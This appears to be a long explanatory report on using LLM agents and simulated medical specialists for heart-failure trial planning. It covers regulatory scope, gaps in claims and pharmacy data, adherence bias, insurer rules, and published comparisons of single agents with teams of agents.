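The heart-failure company wants its agents mostly for internal planning, much of which FDA's draft does not cover. The draft excludes drug discovery. It also excludes AI that makes operations more efficient, such as by managing internal workflows or drafting a submission, provided the use does not affect patient safety, drug quality or the reliability of a study's results.

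That proviso matters for a system that suggests whom to enrol, because enrolling the wrong patients affects how reliable a trial's results are. FDA's definition of regulatory decision-making also covers some actions by companies, not only its own rulings, and it names the application that a company files before testing a new drug in people. The draft does not discuss a case like this one. The table shows where different uses of the same adherence count would fall on a plain reading.

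| What the company does with the count | Likely position |
|---|---|
| Decides whether to fund the tablet or the sensor first | Internal planning, outside the draft |
| Has an agent write up the count for a submission | Drafting, outside the draft if safety and reliability are unaffected |
| Uses it to justify an enrolment rule in a trial under FDA oversight | Unclear, possibly inside, and worth raising with FDA early |
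| Compares trial participants with similar patients in the claims data to show that the tablet works | Inside the draft if AI produced the comparison |
| Supports the sensor's application with claims or registry data | Device guidance on real-world evidence |

A use can fall outside the draft and still be unsafe. No regulator will check the advice behind a company's internal decision to fund one product and drop another, so the company has to set its own standard of evidence. A framework like VITAL is more useful for such decisions than for a submission, where FDA's reviewers will impose their own standard.

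The use of a result can also change after the work is done. A count produced as background for a planning meeting may be used two years later to justify an enrolment rule. By then the company may have replaced the model and refreshed the claims data, so it could not repeat the original run. FDA allows companies to keep some credibility reports on file and produce them on request, for example during an inspection, but a company can only do that if it saved the query, the data version and the agents' records at the time. Storing these for every planning run costs little compared with a trial, and the company cannot know in advance which runs it will need.

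## Joining the pathway data and checking what they can show

A saved query lets the company repeat a count two years later, but the repeat will contain the same error if the bills never recorded the tablets. All four kinds of pathway data were created for purposes other than planning a trial, and their gaps follow from those purposes. Doctors write notes to look after patients, hospitals assign codes partly to get paid, and pharmacies send bills to collect money. A fairly cheap check can expose most of the gaps, though it can't always fill them.

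### Guidelines and everyday practice

Committees of specialists write guidelines, mostly from trial results, and revise them every few years. A guideline doesn't record how many eligible patients receive the recommended treatment or why the others don't.

Recommended and usual care can differ widely. SGLT2 inhibitors, tablets first sold for diabetes, now have the strongest grade of recommendation for heart failure. *Medicare Part D formulary coverage of SGLT2 inhibitors across cardiovascular-kidney-metabolic indications, 2019–2026* (Jain and McCoy, 2026) cites an estimate that among patients with such a recommendation, only 11.9% of those with diabetes and 3.1% of those without it received one. A simulated cardiologist that treats the guideline as usual care would greatly overestimate how many patients take these drugs. One that copies usual care into the control group would compare the weekly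 tablet with treatment that most cardiologists consider inadequate. The company needs data on both recommended and usual care, clearly labelled.

Dates cause a second error. US regulators approved the first SGLT2 inhibitor for heart failure, dapagliflozin, in 2020, so an agent that applied today's guideline to records from 2019 would count almost every patient as undertreated. Analysts can avoid this by matching each patient to the guideline in force on the day of treatment, then calculating the share of eligible patients who received the drug. A clinician then reads a sample of charts from those who didn't, looking for a reason such as low blood pressure, kidney trouble, refusal or cost.

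### Codes, notes and empty fields

Diagnosis codes are easy to search but show little about how ill a patient is and almost nothing about why a treatment ended. *Adherence and persistence with istradefylline treatment in patients with Parkinson's disease*, a US claims study, lists both gaps among its limitations. Free text more often gives the reason for stopping, in phrases like "stopped, dizzy" or "can't afford it". *Developing and evaluating per-protocol adherence definitions in a large pragmatic clinical trial*, on a trial comparing two diuretics (tablets that remove excess fluid), reports that pharmacy records rarely document that a patient has stopped a drug.

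LLMs can read far more notes than human reviewers can, which is one of the better reasons for using agents here. But notes are easy to misread. Doctors copy old text into new notes, "no history of heart failure" contains the words "heart failure", and a note that a doctor prescribed a tablet doesn't show that anyone collected it.

Insurers can also influence the codes, because a doctor who knows that an insurer relies on them has a reason to choose the code that gets the drug approved. *Barriers to prescribing and insurance approval of SGLT2 inhibitors for heart failure* surveyed 214 treating physicians and 98 insurance physicians in Jordan, and 59% of the insurance physicians reported relying on diagnosis codes over clinical documentation.

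Some fields are often empty. *Evaluating generalizability of oncology trial results to real-world patients* (Orcutt, Chen and colleagues, 2025) used a database of coded and free-text records from about 280 US cancer clinics. Performance status, a score of how well a patient manages daily life, was unknown for 53% of patients with advanced lung cancer and 68% of those with metastatic prostate cancer. A simulated oncologist asked which of these patients were fit enough for a trial would have to guess for more than half of them. Four basic laboratory values were all missing for 31% to 54% of patients, depending on the cancer.

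In heart failure, the corresponding fields are the ejection fraction (the share of blood the heart pumps out with each beat) and the symptom grade. Filling in missing values with an average would be risky because clinicians may take these measurements most often in the patients they are worried about.

To check the codes, two clinicians could read 200 charts without seeing the system's labels, 100 from patients the system included and 100 from patients it left out. They can find patients the definition misses only in the second hundred.

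### Implants billed without a model

Insurance claims also generally don't show which pressure sensor a patient received. Most medical devices sold in the US carry a unique device identifier, a code that specifies the maker and model and often the batch or serial number, but claims usually omit it. The hospital's bill instead has a procedure code, which records that a doctor implanted a pressure sensor but doesn't distinguish between competitors' products or between old and new versions of one product.

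Suppose claims show 1,000 sensor implants, and 80 of the patients needed a second procedure within a year (the numbers are invented). The system reports a failure rate of 8% for sensors of this kind, and the company designs its own sensor to avoid whatever causes the failures. But 800 of the patients had model A and 200 had model B, and each model failed in 40 patients, so the failure rate was 5% for model A and 20% for model B. It would be more useful for the company to find out what is wrong with model B, but the claims data cannot show that the two models differ.

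Hospitals often keep the device identifier in an operating-theatre log or on a sticker in the chart. The company could match bills to logs at a few hospitals and report the share of implants with a known model. Where that share is low, the system should answer questions about the procedure but not the product. It should be equally careful with questions about use after implantation, because a monthly bill for remote monitoring doesn't show how many readings the patient sent, though the manufacturer's transmission log would.

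### From refills to tablets taken

Researchers usually estimate adherence from pharmacy refills with a measure called the proportion of days covered (PDC):

PDC = days with supply ÷ days in the period.

Patients usually count as adherent if their PDC is at least 0.80. Suppose a patient collects a 30-day supply four times in 180 days. The PDC is 120 ÷ 180 = 0.67, so the adherence agent labels the patient non-adherent. If the patient also paid cash for two more 30-day fills that the data don't show, the true PDC is 180 ÷ 180 = 1.0.

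Smaller choices also change the result. If the doctor paused the drug for 40 days because of a kidney problem, those days arguably shouldn't count, and the original four fills give 120 ÷ 140 = 0.86, which is adherent. Analysts must also decide whether to count days in hospital, when the hospital supplies the tablets. An older measure, the medication possession ratio, also divides days of supply by days in the period, as *Adherence to oral thromboprophylaxis in atrial fibrillation* explains. However, analysts often add up everything dispensed, so a patient who refills early can score above 1. An agent that switches between the two measures, or between two rules for hospital days, will produce different patients from the same billing records.

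Two patients can also have a PDC of 0.67 for different reasons. One forgets his tablet one day in three. The other took hers every day for four months, then stopped because it made her dizzy. A weekly tablet might help him, but it would not help her if it had the same side effect. The company therefore needs the pattern of gaps as well as the average.

Cepeda, Fife and colleagues (2017) provide the best available measurement of missing fills in *Quantification of missing prescriptions in commercial claims databases*. They linked a large US claims database to a pharmacy database that records purchases however the patient pays, and followed 1.4 million patients on medicines from four classes for a year. The claims lacked 25% of the fills in the pharmacy database. They had no fills for 19% of patients and only some of the fills for another 13%. The claims were incomplete for 40% of patients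 on diuretics, which many people with heart failure take.

Patients paid cash for only 14% of the missing fills. Medicare, the US public insurance mainly for people aged 65 and over, paid for 24%, and about 60% went through commercial insurers. Almost half of those commercial fills were for patients with more than one health plan, whose second insurer's payments did not reach the database. So if the heart-failure company corrected only for cash, most of the gap would probably remain. Older patients, who make up much of the heart-failure population, were the worst affected, and the claims had none of the fills for 40% of patients aged 65 or over.

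These figures date from 2014 and 2015, and the study left out patients who had more fills in the claims than in the pharmacy database, so the overall gap may be somewhat smaller. An earlier study, *Data for drugs available through low-cost prescription drug programs*, however, concluded that claims do contain cheap generic purchases. Pharmacies may report only some of these purchases to insurers. In Cepeda and colleagues' published tables, 83% of cash fills were missing. The share probably varies by pharmacy and plan, so the company has to measure it in its own data.

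Even a complete record of filled prescriptions doesn't prove that patients took the medicine. *Linking Dispense Data to Electronic Health Orders* found a matching fill for 76.9% of antibiotic orders for children's ear infections. Over 98% of the pharmacies involved had reported to the system, so most of the unmatched prescriptions were probably never collected. The study cites an estimate that about 62% of patients take such antibiotics as directed.

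*Medication Nonadherence*, a review, finds no universal gold standard for measuring adherence. Electronic monitors that log each dose come closest for daily use, and pharmacy claims may be the best source on whether a patient ever started the medication. A sensible check would be to give a few hundred patients monitored bottles and compare the logged doses with their refills. The company should also find out how many pharmacies its data cover. *Integrating Pharmacy and Registry Data Strengthens Clinical Assessments of Patient Adherence* points out that in records from a single pharmacy, patients who start filling more of their prescriptions there appear to have become more adherent.

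### When missed tablets look like a failing drug

Suppose that 60% of patients respond to a heart medicine if they take it and 20% improve if they do not, and that half of them take it (again invented). The response across everyone with a prescription is

0.5 × 60% + 0.5 × 20% = 40%.

The medicine works well in the patients who take it, but a records agent that sees only prescriptions and outcomes reports a 40% response. The simulated cardiologist concludes that the medicine is mediocre and recommends a drug that works in a different way. Patients actually need an easier way to take the same medicine, which is the whole case for the weekly tablet. Doctors can make the same mistake. The asthma study of pharmacy and registry data describes a cycle in which symptoms stay uncontrolled, the doctor reviews the patient and steps up the treatment, and nobody notices that the patient wasn't taking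 the original treatment.

Joining refills to outcomes lets the system compare them directly, but missing fills distort the comparison. Suppose 500 of 1,000 patients take the drug, and 200 of those 500 pay cash, so their fills are not recorded. The system then counts 700 people as non-adherent, and 220 of them (31%) respond. The apparent difference in response rates between takers and non-takers shrinks from 40 percentage points to 29. Cepeda and colleagues made a similar calculation for a drug that doubles the risk of an event. If 20% of users are mislabelled as non-users in the claims, the drug appears to multiply the risk by only 1.7, and if 40% are mislabelled, by 1.5. Both figures assume that the mislabelling is unrelated to the outcome. If sicker patients more often buy cheap generics for cash, the error could be larger and hard to predict.

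### Why people who take their tablets do better anyway

Suppose now that the company recovers every missing fill and finds that 60% of takers respond, compared with 20% of non-takers. A drug with no effect could produce the same figures if people who take tablets reliably were also more likely to recover. Researchers call this the healthy-adherer effect. It differs from confounding by indication, in which sicker patients receive different treatments from healthier ones.

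The classic evidence comes from the Coronary Drug Project, a trial of heart medicines in men who had survived a heart attack. About a fifth of the men died within five years, whether they received clofibrate, one of the drugs, or a placebo. James Lind Library's *Two main ways to analyze clinical trial data* describes what happened when the investigators divided each group by adherence, using a cut-off of 80% of the tablets, and reports a similar result in a later trial of aspirin.

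| Trial | Group | Deaths with good adherence | Deaths with poor adherence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coronary Drug Project | Clofibrate | 15.0% | 24.6% |
| Coronary Drug Project | Placebo | 15.1% | 28.2% |
| Aspirin Myocardial Infarction Study | Aspirin | 6.1% | 21.9% |
| Aspirin Myocardial Infarction Study | Placebo | 5.1% | 22.0% |

In the clofibrate group, the death rate was almost ten percentage points lower among patients who took the drug properly than among those who didn't. In the placebo group, the same difference was thirteen points, and it hardly changed when the investigators adjusted for 40 characteristics measured at the start of the trial. The difference in the clofibrate group alone therefore doesn't show that the drug reduced deaths.

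Nobody has fully explained the effect. People who take their tablets may also eat better and keep their appointments, and some patients stop because they are already getting worse. *Why is greater medication adherence associated with better outcomes* cites earlier work in which people who took their placebo had fewer motor-vehicle and workplace accidents, which suggests they were more careful in general. Illness also plays a part in ordinary practice. In *Adherence to cardioprotective medications and mortality among patients with diabetes*, 42% of non-adherent patients had heart failure, compared with 34% of adherent patients, and kidney disease was also more common in the non-adherent group.

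In *Improved adherence adjustment in the Coronary Drug Project*, Murray and Hernán (2018) dispute a view many statisticians held for decades, that the placebo result proved no adjustment for adherence could be trusted. The original analysis used only what was known about the men at the start, but the trial also examined them every four months. Murray and Hernán used those later visits to estimate how likely each man was to be taking his tablets, given his health at the time. They then gave more weight to men whose behaviour was unusual for their condition, such as those who kept taking the placebo while their health declined, because these men represent similar men who stopped. This adjustment removed most of the difference in deaths, leaving estimates between −0.7 and 4.5 percentage points.

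Their argument is convincing within its limits, but the confidence intervals are wide. The main estimate was close to zero, with a range from about 12 points in one direction to 13 in the other. The method also needs detailed data. The trial regularly recorded symptoms, smoking, exercise, blood tests and heart tracings, and clinicians looked at the pill bottles. Claims contain almost none of this, and health records contain it irregularly. The heart-failure company could attempt such an adjustment at a hospital with good records, but it shouldn't accept one an agent ran on claims alone.

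Analysts can check the adjustment by testing whether adherence appears to prevent something the drug can't affect, such as accidents. If it does, the adjustment has failed.

### Insurers' rules that look like clinical preference

Payment data record what an insurer agreed to pay for. Under step therapy, the insurer pays for a drug only after the patient has tried a cheaper one. Under prior authorisation, the doctor must get the insurer's approval first. Both rules change what doctors prescribe, but the prescription doesn't show whether a rule affected it.

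Zhou, Lacaille and colleagues (2025), in *The impact of biosimilar use on healthcare utilization among new users*, measured one such change in British Columbia, Canada. Etanercept is an injected drug for inflammatory arthritis, and biosimilars are close copies made by other companies. From 18 July 2017, the public drug programme paid for etanercept in new patients only if they received a biosimilar. The biosimilar share among new users rose from 0.06% before the rule to 78.3% after it. A simulated rheumatologist trained on those prescriptions would represent the switch as a sudden change in doctors' preferences. Patients who started just before and just after the date had similar numbers of doctor visits and hospital admissions, although the estimate for admissions was imprecise, so better results can't easily explain the switch.

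A new source of payment can have an equally large effect. Xie, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Association between a regional reimbursement policy and treatment escalation*, studied 147 patients with high pressure in the arteries of the lungs at one Chinese hospital. The share taking two or more targeted drugs rose from 27.4% to 80.5% after the province began reimbursing one of them. The study only compared treatment before and after the policy, so other changes in practice may have contributed.

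The heart-failure company faces a version of this problem now. Jain and McCoy examined the drug lists of all Medicare drug plans and found that step therapy applied to none of the listings for empagliflozin, an SGLT2 inhibitor, in 2025 and to 18% in 2026. For dapagliflozin, its close competitor, the figure was 1.2%. The plans with the rule in effect require patients to try dapagliflozin first. Jain and McCoy did not measure what doctors then prescribed, but a system using the 2026 claims could easily attribute the order in which patients try these drugs to cardiologists when insurers set it.

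Refused claims won't reveal all of this. Salzbrenner, Scheier and Qiu (2025) note in *Prior Authorization of Medication and Its Influence on Provider Behavior* that prescribers have changed what they prescribe to avoid asking for approval, and requests they never made won't appear as refusals. A better check is to compare what the same doctors prescribe for similar patients with different insurers, and before and after a rule takes effect. A clinical preference should stay the same across insurers. Insurers' rules usually vary enough for this comparison. For example, in *Prior Authorization, Quantity Limits, and Step Therapy for Patient-Administered Antiemetics*, step therapy applied to 2.0% of brand-name anti-nausea listings in plans sold under the Affordable Care Act and 19.6% in Medicaid, the US public insurance for people with low incomes.

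Jain and McCoy conclude that insurers' restrictions are probably not a major reason for the low use of SGLT2 inhibitors in Medicare. At least 98% of the Medicare drug lists offered one without prior authorisation in every year studied. Their study had no data on what patients pay at the pharmacy, which could still be a reason. In the Jordanian survey, by contrast, 68% of treating physicians called prior authorisation a major barrier, so an agent that has learned about coverage in one country has little basis for advice about another.

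### Payment is a poor measure of need

A developer who uses high spending to find unmet need can overlook groups on whom the health system spends less. *Representational Veracity in Data Science Health Research* describes the best-known example, an algorithm that used future health costs to identify the sickest patients. Obermeyer and colleagues found that it gave Black patients lower scores for need than equally ill White patients because the health system had historically spent less on Black patients.

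An ordinary accuracy test would not have caught this. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* points out that cost was predicted equally well for both groups. The fault was in choosing to predict cost. Counting diagnoses instead helps only partly, because a person who rarely sees a doctor receives few diagnoses. *Algorithms to Improve Fairness in Medicare Risk Adjustment* makes this point about minority groups, whose undiagnosed conditions lower the spending a model predicts for them.

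In an invented example, two counties each have 500 people who would benefit from the pressure sensor. In the first, insurers pay for regular cardiology visits, and 400 of these people appear in the claims. In the second, coverage is poor and only 100 appear. The system therefore estimates four times as much need in the first county and recommends running the trial at hospitals there. The trial then collects no data on patients in the second county, where undetected deterioration is probably more common and a sensor might help most.

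The company should therefore compare its data with a source that covers everyone. *Evaluating the generalizability of commercial healthcare claims data* made this comparison for medical procedures. Hip replacements appeared in commercial claims at 1.29 times the reference rate, cardiac stress tests at 0.19 times, and dialysis at 0.20 times. Medicare pays for most dialysis in the US, which probably explains the low dialysis figure. A simulated kidney specialist built from those claims would be based on about one in five of the dialysis sessions that take place.

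### Linking one person's records

Record linkage means finding the entries in different databases that belong to the same person. Cepeda and colleagues used databases that an algorithm had joined by comparing 14 encrypted items, including name, date of birth and address. The data company estimated that 1–2% of matches joined records from two different people and that the algorithm missed about 3.5% of true matches.

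Even a 3.5% miss rate would leave about 350 of the heart-failure company's 10,000 recently admitted patients without a pharmacy record. If the adherence agent assumes that patients without a record collected nothing, it will add all 350 to the group labelled non-adherent, which had only 3,000 members. The agent must distinguish "no record" from "no fills". The company should also compare unmatched patients with matched ones, because people who move house or change their names may be harder to match.

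Some systems combine data from different sources without linking records that belong to the same person. *SynthAgent* (Aghaee, Asgarian and Jeon, 2026) describes a multi-agent system that simulates patients with obesity and mental illness, using claims from 70,000 people, national health surveys and published case reports. For each simulated patient, an agent picks the most similar survey participant and the three most similar claims histories, and other agents build a full profile from them. Another language model then scored 120 profiles for completeness, consistency and plausibility. This may be a reasonable way to produce practice cases, but it can't show how often missed tablets lead to a hospital admission, because nobody observed both in the same person.

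Data for recent months may also be incomplete, because hospitals may send bills weeks or months after treatment and insurers later correct or reverse some of them. The company's context of use covers data up to June 2026, so an extract made in July would lack many of the May and June admissions, and the system might wrongly report that admissions are falling. The company can measure the delay by comparing the same month in two successive extracts, then exclude the months that are still incomplete. It will need to repeat this whenever the vendor refreshes the data.

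Patients also change insurers, for example when they get a new job or turn 65. The old insurer's data then end, and the patient appears to have stopped every medicine on the same day. Analysts usually require continuous enrolment to avoid this, but that narrows the group. Rung, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *Dosing patterns and dose effects of sacubitril/valsartan*, studied a heart-failure medicine in 2,977 members of a health plan, all of whom had at least nine months of continuous enrolment around the start of treatment and three months of refills with good adherence. That is a fair design for studying doses, but it would be a poor source for a company interested in people who miss their tablets, because the study excluded them.

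Privacy rules limit how far anyone can repair these problems. Data vendors typically replace names with codes, shorten postcodes and sometimes shift dates, and their contracts forbid customers from identifying patients. Each added source makes a person easier to identify, so a vendor may refuse to join the fourth kind of data to the other three. The pharmacist can't check the 200 medicine histories if nobody may trace those patients. The company should therefore arrange access at one or two hospitals, with any ethical approval required, before it relies on the check.

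Some places have fewer of these problems. British Columbia's pharmacy database records every medicine dispensed to residents, regardless of who pays, and researchers can combine it with hospital and doctor records for the whole population. A company might learn more about missed tablets from this data than from a much larger set of American insurance claims, though the coverage rules would differ.

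### A checklist, and when to decline an answer

The order of these checks matters, because an error in an early step can look like a finding in a later one.

1. Write down the patient group, the dates, the adherence formula and the treatment of hospital days before running any query.
2. For each patient, mark the days on which the data could have recorded a visit or a refill, and ignore the rest.
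3. Remove the latest months until two successive extracts agree.
4. Report how many patients have no match in each source, and how they differ from the others.
5. Have clinicians read charts from both included and excluded patients. For implants, compare the bills with hospital logs.
6. Compare refills with a source that records every form of payment, and in a smaller group with monitored bottles.
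7. List each insurer's rules by date, and look for prescribing that changes with the rule or the insurer.
8. Compare the group with the whole population of patients, and name the people who are missing.
9. Recalculate the answer with the worst plausible value for each remaining gap.

Therefore, if any plausible size of a known gap would change the decision, the system must answer that the data cannot settle the question.

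Suppose the company will proceed with its enrolment plan only if at least 25% of recently admitted patients fail to collect their daily tablets (the figures are invented). The adherence agent counts 3,000 such patients out of 10,000, or 30%. Nobody has yet measured how many purchases are missing from the claims, but experience with similar data suggests that between 10% and 40% of the 3,000 did buy their tablets. The true share would then be between 18% and 27%. Because that range includes 25%, the system must decline to answer and state which measurement is missing.

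The pharmacist then checks her 200 histories and finds that 80 of those patients had collected their tablets after all. Allowing for chance, between 33% and 47% of the 3,000 are mislabelled, which leaves a true share of 16% to 20%. With this range, the system can now return an answer of no.

Some questions cannot be answered by adding more data of the same kind. Refill records cannot show whether a patient swallowed the tablets, procedure codes cannot identify the model of an implant, and a readmission after a prescription cannot establish that the drug failed. The system should decline to answer such questions, however many patients are in its data, and name the source that could answer them, such as a monitored pill bottle, an implant log or a trial.

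## Building simulated specialists and testing them against real ones

Even with sound data, the heart-failure company depends on its simulated cardiologist's conclusions. Two real cardiologists can recommend different trials from the same refill counts, so the company can't test a simulated one with an answer key alone. It has to find out where the agent's advice comes from, whether a team of agents adds anything to a single one, and whose answers to compare the advice with.

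### How an agent becomes a specialist

Developers usually begin with a role instruction, a paragraph at the top of the model's prompt. For the heart-failure company, they might instruct the model to act as a cardiologist who runs a heart-failure clinic, advise on trial design, and list the facts that would change its advice. The instructions for MIRA, the agent that treats single patients, open by describing the model as "a medical superintelligence". That description contains no medical information, but the rest of the instructions, printed in the supplement to *Towards autonomous medical artificial intelligence agents*, are more useful because they set the order of work. MIRA has to take a history, request a plan, order every test in the plan, plan again, and check the medicines before closing the case.

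The next step is retrieval, in which a search tool finds the guideline passages relevant to the question and adds them to the model's input, so that the answer depends less on what the model learned in training. The developer has to record the edition and country of each guideline.

Simulated specialists differ most in their tools and patient context. Microsoft's *Developing next-generation cancer care management with multi-agent orchestration* describes agents for tumour boards, the meetings at which cancer specialists agree on a patient's treatment. The radiology agent runs a model trained on medical images. The pathology agent connects to another company's software for reading tissue slides, the staging agent consults the standard staging guidelines, and a history agent arranges the patient's records by date for all the others. Microsoft says in a disclaimer that nobody has established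 how well the product performs for diagnosis or treatment, so it is useful here only as an example of how to build such agents.

The last two steps are a discussion and a rule for combining views. In *Lessons Learned from Evaluation of LLM based Multi-agents in Safer Therapy Recommendation*, Wu, Chen and colleagues (2025) built a team of agents for patients with several chronic diseases, whose treatments often clash. A general practitioner (GP) agent reads the case, sets treatment goals and lists the conflicts, such as two drugs that interact. It calls in specialist agents only for conflicts outside its expertise. If a conflict needs only one specialist, that agent answers directly. If it needs several, each gives a view and assesses the others' views, for up to five rounds or until they agree. If they still disagree, a mediator agent summarises the arguments and proposes a settlement. The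 GP agent then writes the revised prescription.

Wu and colleagues stopped at five rounds because the agents mostly repeated themselves after that. In an earlier version, every specialist wrote its own medication plan at the start and the system merged the plans. The teams grew too large, and the merged plans contained unnecessary drugs. A trial planner that merged specialists' exclusion criteria would probably end up with too many of them. If four simulated specialists each independently exclude a fifth of patients, about 41% (0.8⁴) can still enrol.

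The rule for combining the agents' answers deserves as much attention as their roles. A vote hides how strong the minority's reasons were, a supervisor's summary can omit them, and a veto gives the most cautious agent control over the trial's design. Whichever rule the heart-failure company picks, it should save the answer each agent gave before the discussion. If the simulated kidney specialist objected to the enrolment rule and then gave way, the medical director needs to see the objection.

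### Whether a role adds knowledge

A role instruction can change which facts a model includes in its answers, although it can't give the model new knowledge. Wu and colleagues' study is a reasonable place to look for this effect because its specialist agents all ran on the same model as the GP agent and differed only in their instructions.

One of their cases was a 73-year-old man who had received a stent, a small tube that holds a heart artery open, two months before he needed urgent lung surgery. His anti-clotting drugs made surgery dangerous, but stopping them risked a clot in the stent. The best plan includes a short-acting drug, such as tirofiban, while the usual drugs are stopped. A team of agents built on Mistral-Small, a fairly small model, recommended tirofiban with sensible timing, while a single agent using the same model did not. The team had no guidelines to search, so the information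 must already have been in the model. Wu and colleagues think the dialogue between agents may have elicited it, though they also found that results depended heavily on the wording of the prompts.

Giving an agent a specialist label can improve its answers, but not reliably. A cardiologist label makes heart-related text more likely, so the answer will probably mention ejection fraction and blood pressure more often and sound more expert. It may also leave out kidney disease or cost. None of the studies described here isolates the label's effect, so the company has to do so by giving the same questions to four versions of the agent: no role, the role alone, the role with current guidelines, and the role with guidelines and patient records. If, hypothetically, the four versions answered 70, 71, 82 and 88 of 100 factual questions correctly, the label would have added one correct answer, which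 could easily be chance, and the guidelines eleven. Swapping the labels is a useful extra check. If the "kidney specialist" answers cardiology questions as well as the "cardiologist" does, the labels affect only the emphasis.

### One general practitioner against a team

Wu and colleagues compared three set-ups. In the plain set-up, a GP agent wrote a treatment plan straight away. In the stepwise set-up, the GP agent first set goals and looked for conflicts. The team set-up added the specialist agents. The researchers ran each set-up on four models (GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3, Qwen2.5-72B and Mistral-Small-24B), using four cases that experienced clinicians had prepared with reference answers.

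In the first case, a woman needed aspirin to prevent a stroke, but it had given her an ulcer, and her ulcer medicine worsened her osteoporosis. In the second, a man with kidney disease and high blood pressure had developed an irregular heartbeat. In the third, a woman was taking warfarin, a blood thinner, and her doctor had prescribed an antibiotic that interacts with it. The fourth case was the man with the stent.

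Two of the measures are standard:

correctness = right actions ÷ (right actions + wrong actions)

completeness = right actions ÷ (right actions + missed actions).

An imprecise action earned half a point. Wu and colleagues also compared the revised plan with the patient's original one. They counted the drug interactions, contraindications, medicines and goals met under each plan, then divided each new count by the old one. These ratios are more informative for a clinician, because a plan can score well on correctness and still leave a patient on more medicines than before.

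In the third case, the plain agents on all four models kept an antibiotic that interacts with warfarin, while every stepwise agent and every team changed it. The step-by-step instructions were enough to solve the problem without the specialists. In the first case, too, the team did no better than the stepwise agent, apart from a few additional suggestions. For the two harder cases, the table gives the number of recommended actions, out of six, that each version found.

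| Model | Irregular heartbeat: plain | Stepwise | Team | Stent and surgery: plain | Stepwise | Team |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 3 | 3 | 3.5 |
| GPT-4o | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 2 | 4 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 4 | 5 | 5 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Mistral-Small | 5 | 4 | 5 | 3 | 3 | 5.5 |

Wu and colleagues conclude that a single GP agent performs as well as a team, because the best single agents met the clinical goals as well as the best teams. The results in the table are slightly more favorable to teams, since for every model in both cases, the team found at least as many actions as the stepwise agent. But stepwise reasoning had made GPT-4o and Mistral-Small worse, so two of the teams' larger gains only restored what the plain agents had already found. For example, all four plain agents correctly stopped one of the anti-clotting drugs five days before surgery, compared with two of the four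 stepwise agents and three of the four teams. In the irregular-heartbeat case, the GPT-4o team also introduced a drug interaction that the single agent had avoided.

Four cases are too few to settle whether a team of agents does better than a single agent. Wu and colleagues report one score for each model and set-up, but the settings allowed answers to vary between runs, so some of the differences may be due to chance. They also acknowledge that the cases were not designed to need a team. Developers have since replaced all four models with much stronger ones. The finding is still a good reason to use a single stepwise agent by default and to ask anyone selling a team for evidence that it does better.

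### The evidence in favour of teams

The clearest gain in a direct comparison was Mistral-Small's result in the stent case, where the team nearly doubled the number of actions found. Wu and colleagues also cite several earlier systems, including ColaCare, as showing the benefits of multi-agent designs in healthcare. Those systems mostly diagnosed patients or answered questions, tasks that usually have one right answer that a second opinion can recover. A treatment plan or trial design, however, has many parts, and each additional adviser can add a harmful one.

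The most prominent recent system with more than one agent is Google's AMIE. According to The Decoder's *AI systems rival doctors in new Nature studies*, one agent talks to the patient while a second checks the case against guidelines in the background. Google compared AMIE with 21 primary care physicians on 100 multi-visit cases, with actors playing the patients by text chat. AMIE matched the physicians on treatment decisions, and its plans were more accurate and followed guidelines more closely. Dividing the work this way makes sense because the two agents have different jobs and use different material. However, because Google compared AMIE with physicians, we can't tell from these results whether two agents work better than one.

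MIRA, by contrast, uses a single LLM. According to TU Dresden's *AI agent MIRA supports clinical workflows in electronic health records* (2026), the researchers rebuilt more than 500 real cases in a simulated emergency department and gave MIRA and the physicians the same eleven tools. Science Media Centre Spain's *Two AI models demonstrate their potential for patient management* gives its diagnostic accuracy as nearly 88%, against 78% for physicians. In the 311 cases that both MIRA and board-certified physicians worked through, MIRA alone was right in 48 and the physicians alone in 18. One agent with good tools can therefore outperform specialists at diagnosis in a simulation, without discussion between agents. MIRA's developers suggest specialised models and supervising agents as future improvements but have not reported testing either.

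A fair test of a team must also account for how much computation it uses. Five agents that talk for five rounds produce far more text than one agent that answers once, and some of the benefit may come simply from more attempts. The company should therefore compare the team with a single agent that uses about as much computation to answer the question several times and choose among its answers.

### Why five agents are not five opinions

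People trust a unanimous panel because they assume its members reached their views separately. Agents built on the same model share its training text and gaps, and often the same input data, so they tend to make the same mistakes. Statisticians measure this with the correlation between errors, ρ, which is 0 when one agent's errors don't help predict another's and 1 when the agents always fail together.

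If n agents each estimate a number, with errors of the same variance σ² and the same correlation ρ between every pair, the variance of their average is

σ² × (1 + (n − 1)ρ) ÷ n.

The average of m fully independent agents would have a variance of σ² ÷ m. Setting the two equal gives the effective number of agents:

m = n ÷ (1 + (n − 1)ρ).

With five agents and a correlation of 0.6, m = 5 ÷ 3.4 = 1.47, so the panel counts as about one and a half independent advisers. Adding members hardly helps, because m approaches 1 ÷ ρ as n grows. Even a thousand such agents would count as fewer than 1.7, while five agents with a correlation of 0.1 would count as 3.6. The 0.6 is only illustrative, and each company has to measure its own correlation.

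The formula applies to averages, but votes on yes-or-no questions follow the same pattern. Suppose five simulated specialists are each right 80% of the time. If their errors are independent, a majority is right 94% of the time, and a unanimous answer is wrong about once in 1,000. If instead all five effectively give one shared answer on 60% of questions and answer independently on the rest, their correlation is 0.6. The majority is then right 86% of the time, and a unanimous answer is wrong about once in six. A unanimous answer would look the same to the medical director in both cases.

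Measuring the correlation between agents' errors requires questions with known answers. In a hypothetical test of 250 questions, two agents each get 50 wrong, a rate of 20%. If their errors were independent, both would be wrong on about 10 questions. If both are wrong on 34, or 13.6%, the correlation is (0.136 − 0.2 × 0.2) ÷ (0.2 × 0.8) = 0.6.

Using models from different companies probably lowers the correlation between agents' errors but doesn't remove it. In Wu and colleagues' warfarin case, the plain agents on four different models all made the same omission, and no version of any model solved the irregular-heartbeat case well. Models from different companies are trained on much of the same medical literature. The heart-failure agents would also share any mistake in the adherence agent's count. Independent data would help more than another agent. Discussion increases the correlation further,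 because agents that read one another's answers can copy errors as well as correct them.

### What should count as a right answer

To score a simulated specialist, the company needs a reference standard to compare each output with. It can use guidelines, recorded decisions, expert panels or later outcomes, but each measures something other than good judgement.

Guidelines are explicit and easy to apply, but scoring against them rewards thorough lists. MIRA averaged 81% per patient, compared with 46% for board-certified physicians. Across the 495 treatment decisions in the supplement, MIRA alone matched the guideline in 191 and the physicians alone in 34, a net advantage of 157 for MIRA. Painkillers account for 99 of the 157, and intravenous fluids for another 18. For blood thinners in patients with a clot in the lung, where the choice can decide whether the patient lives, the net advantage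 was four, which could be chance.

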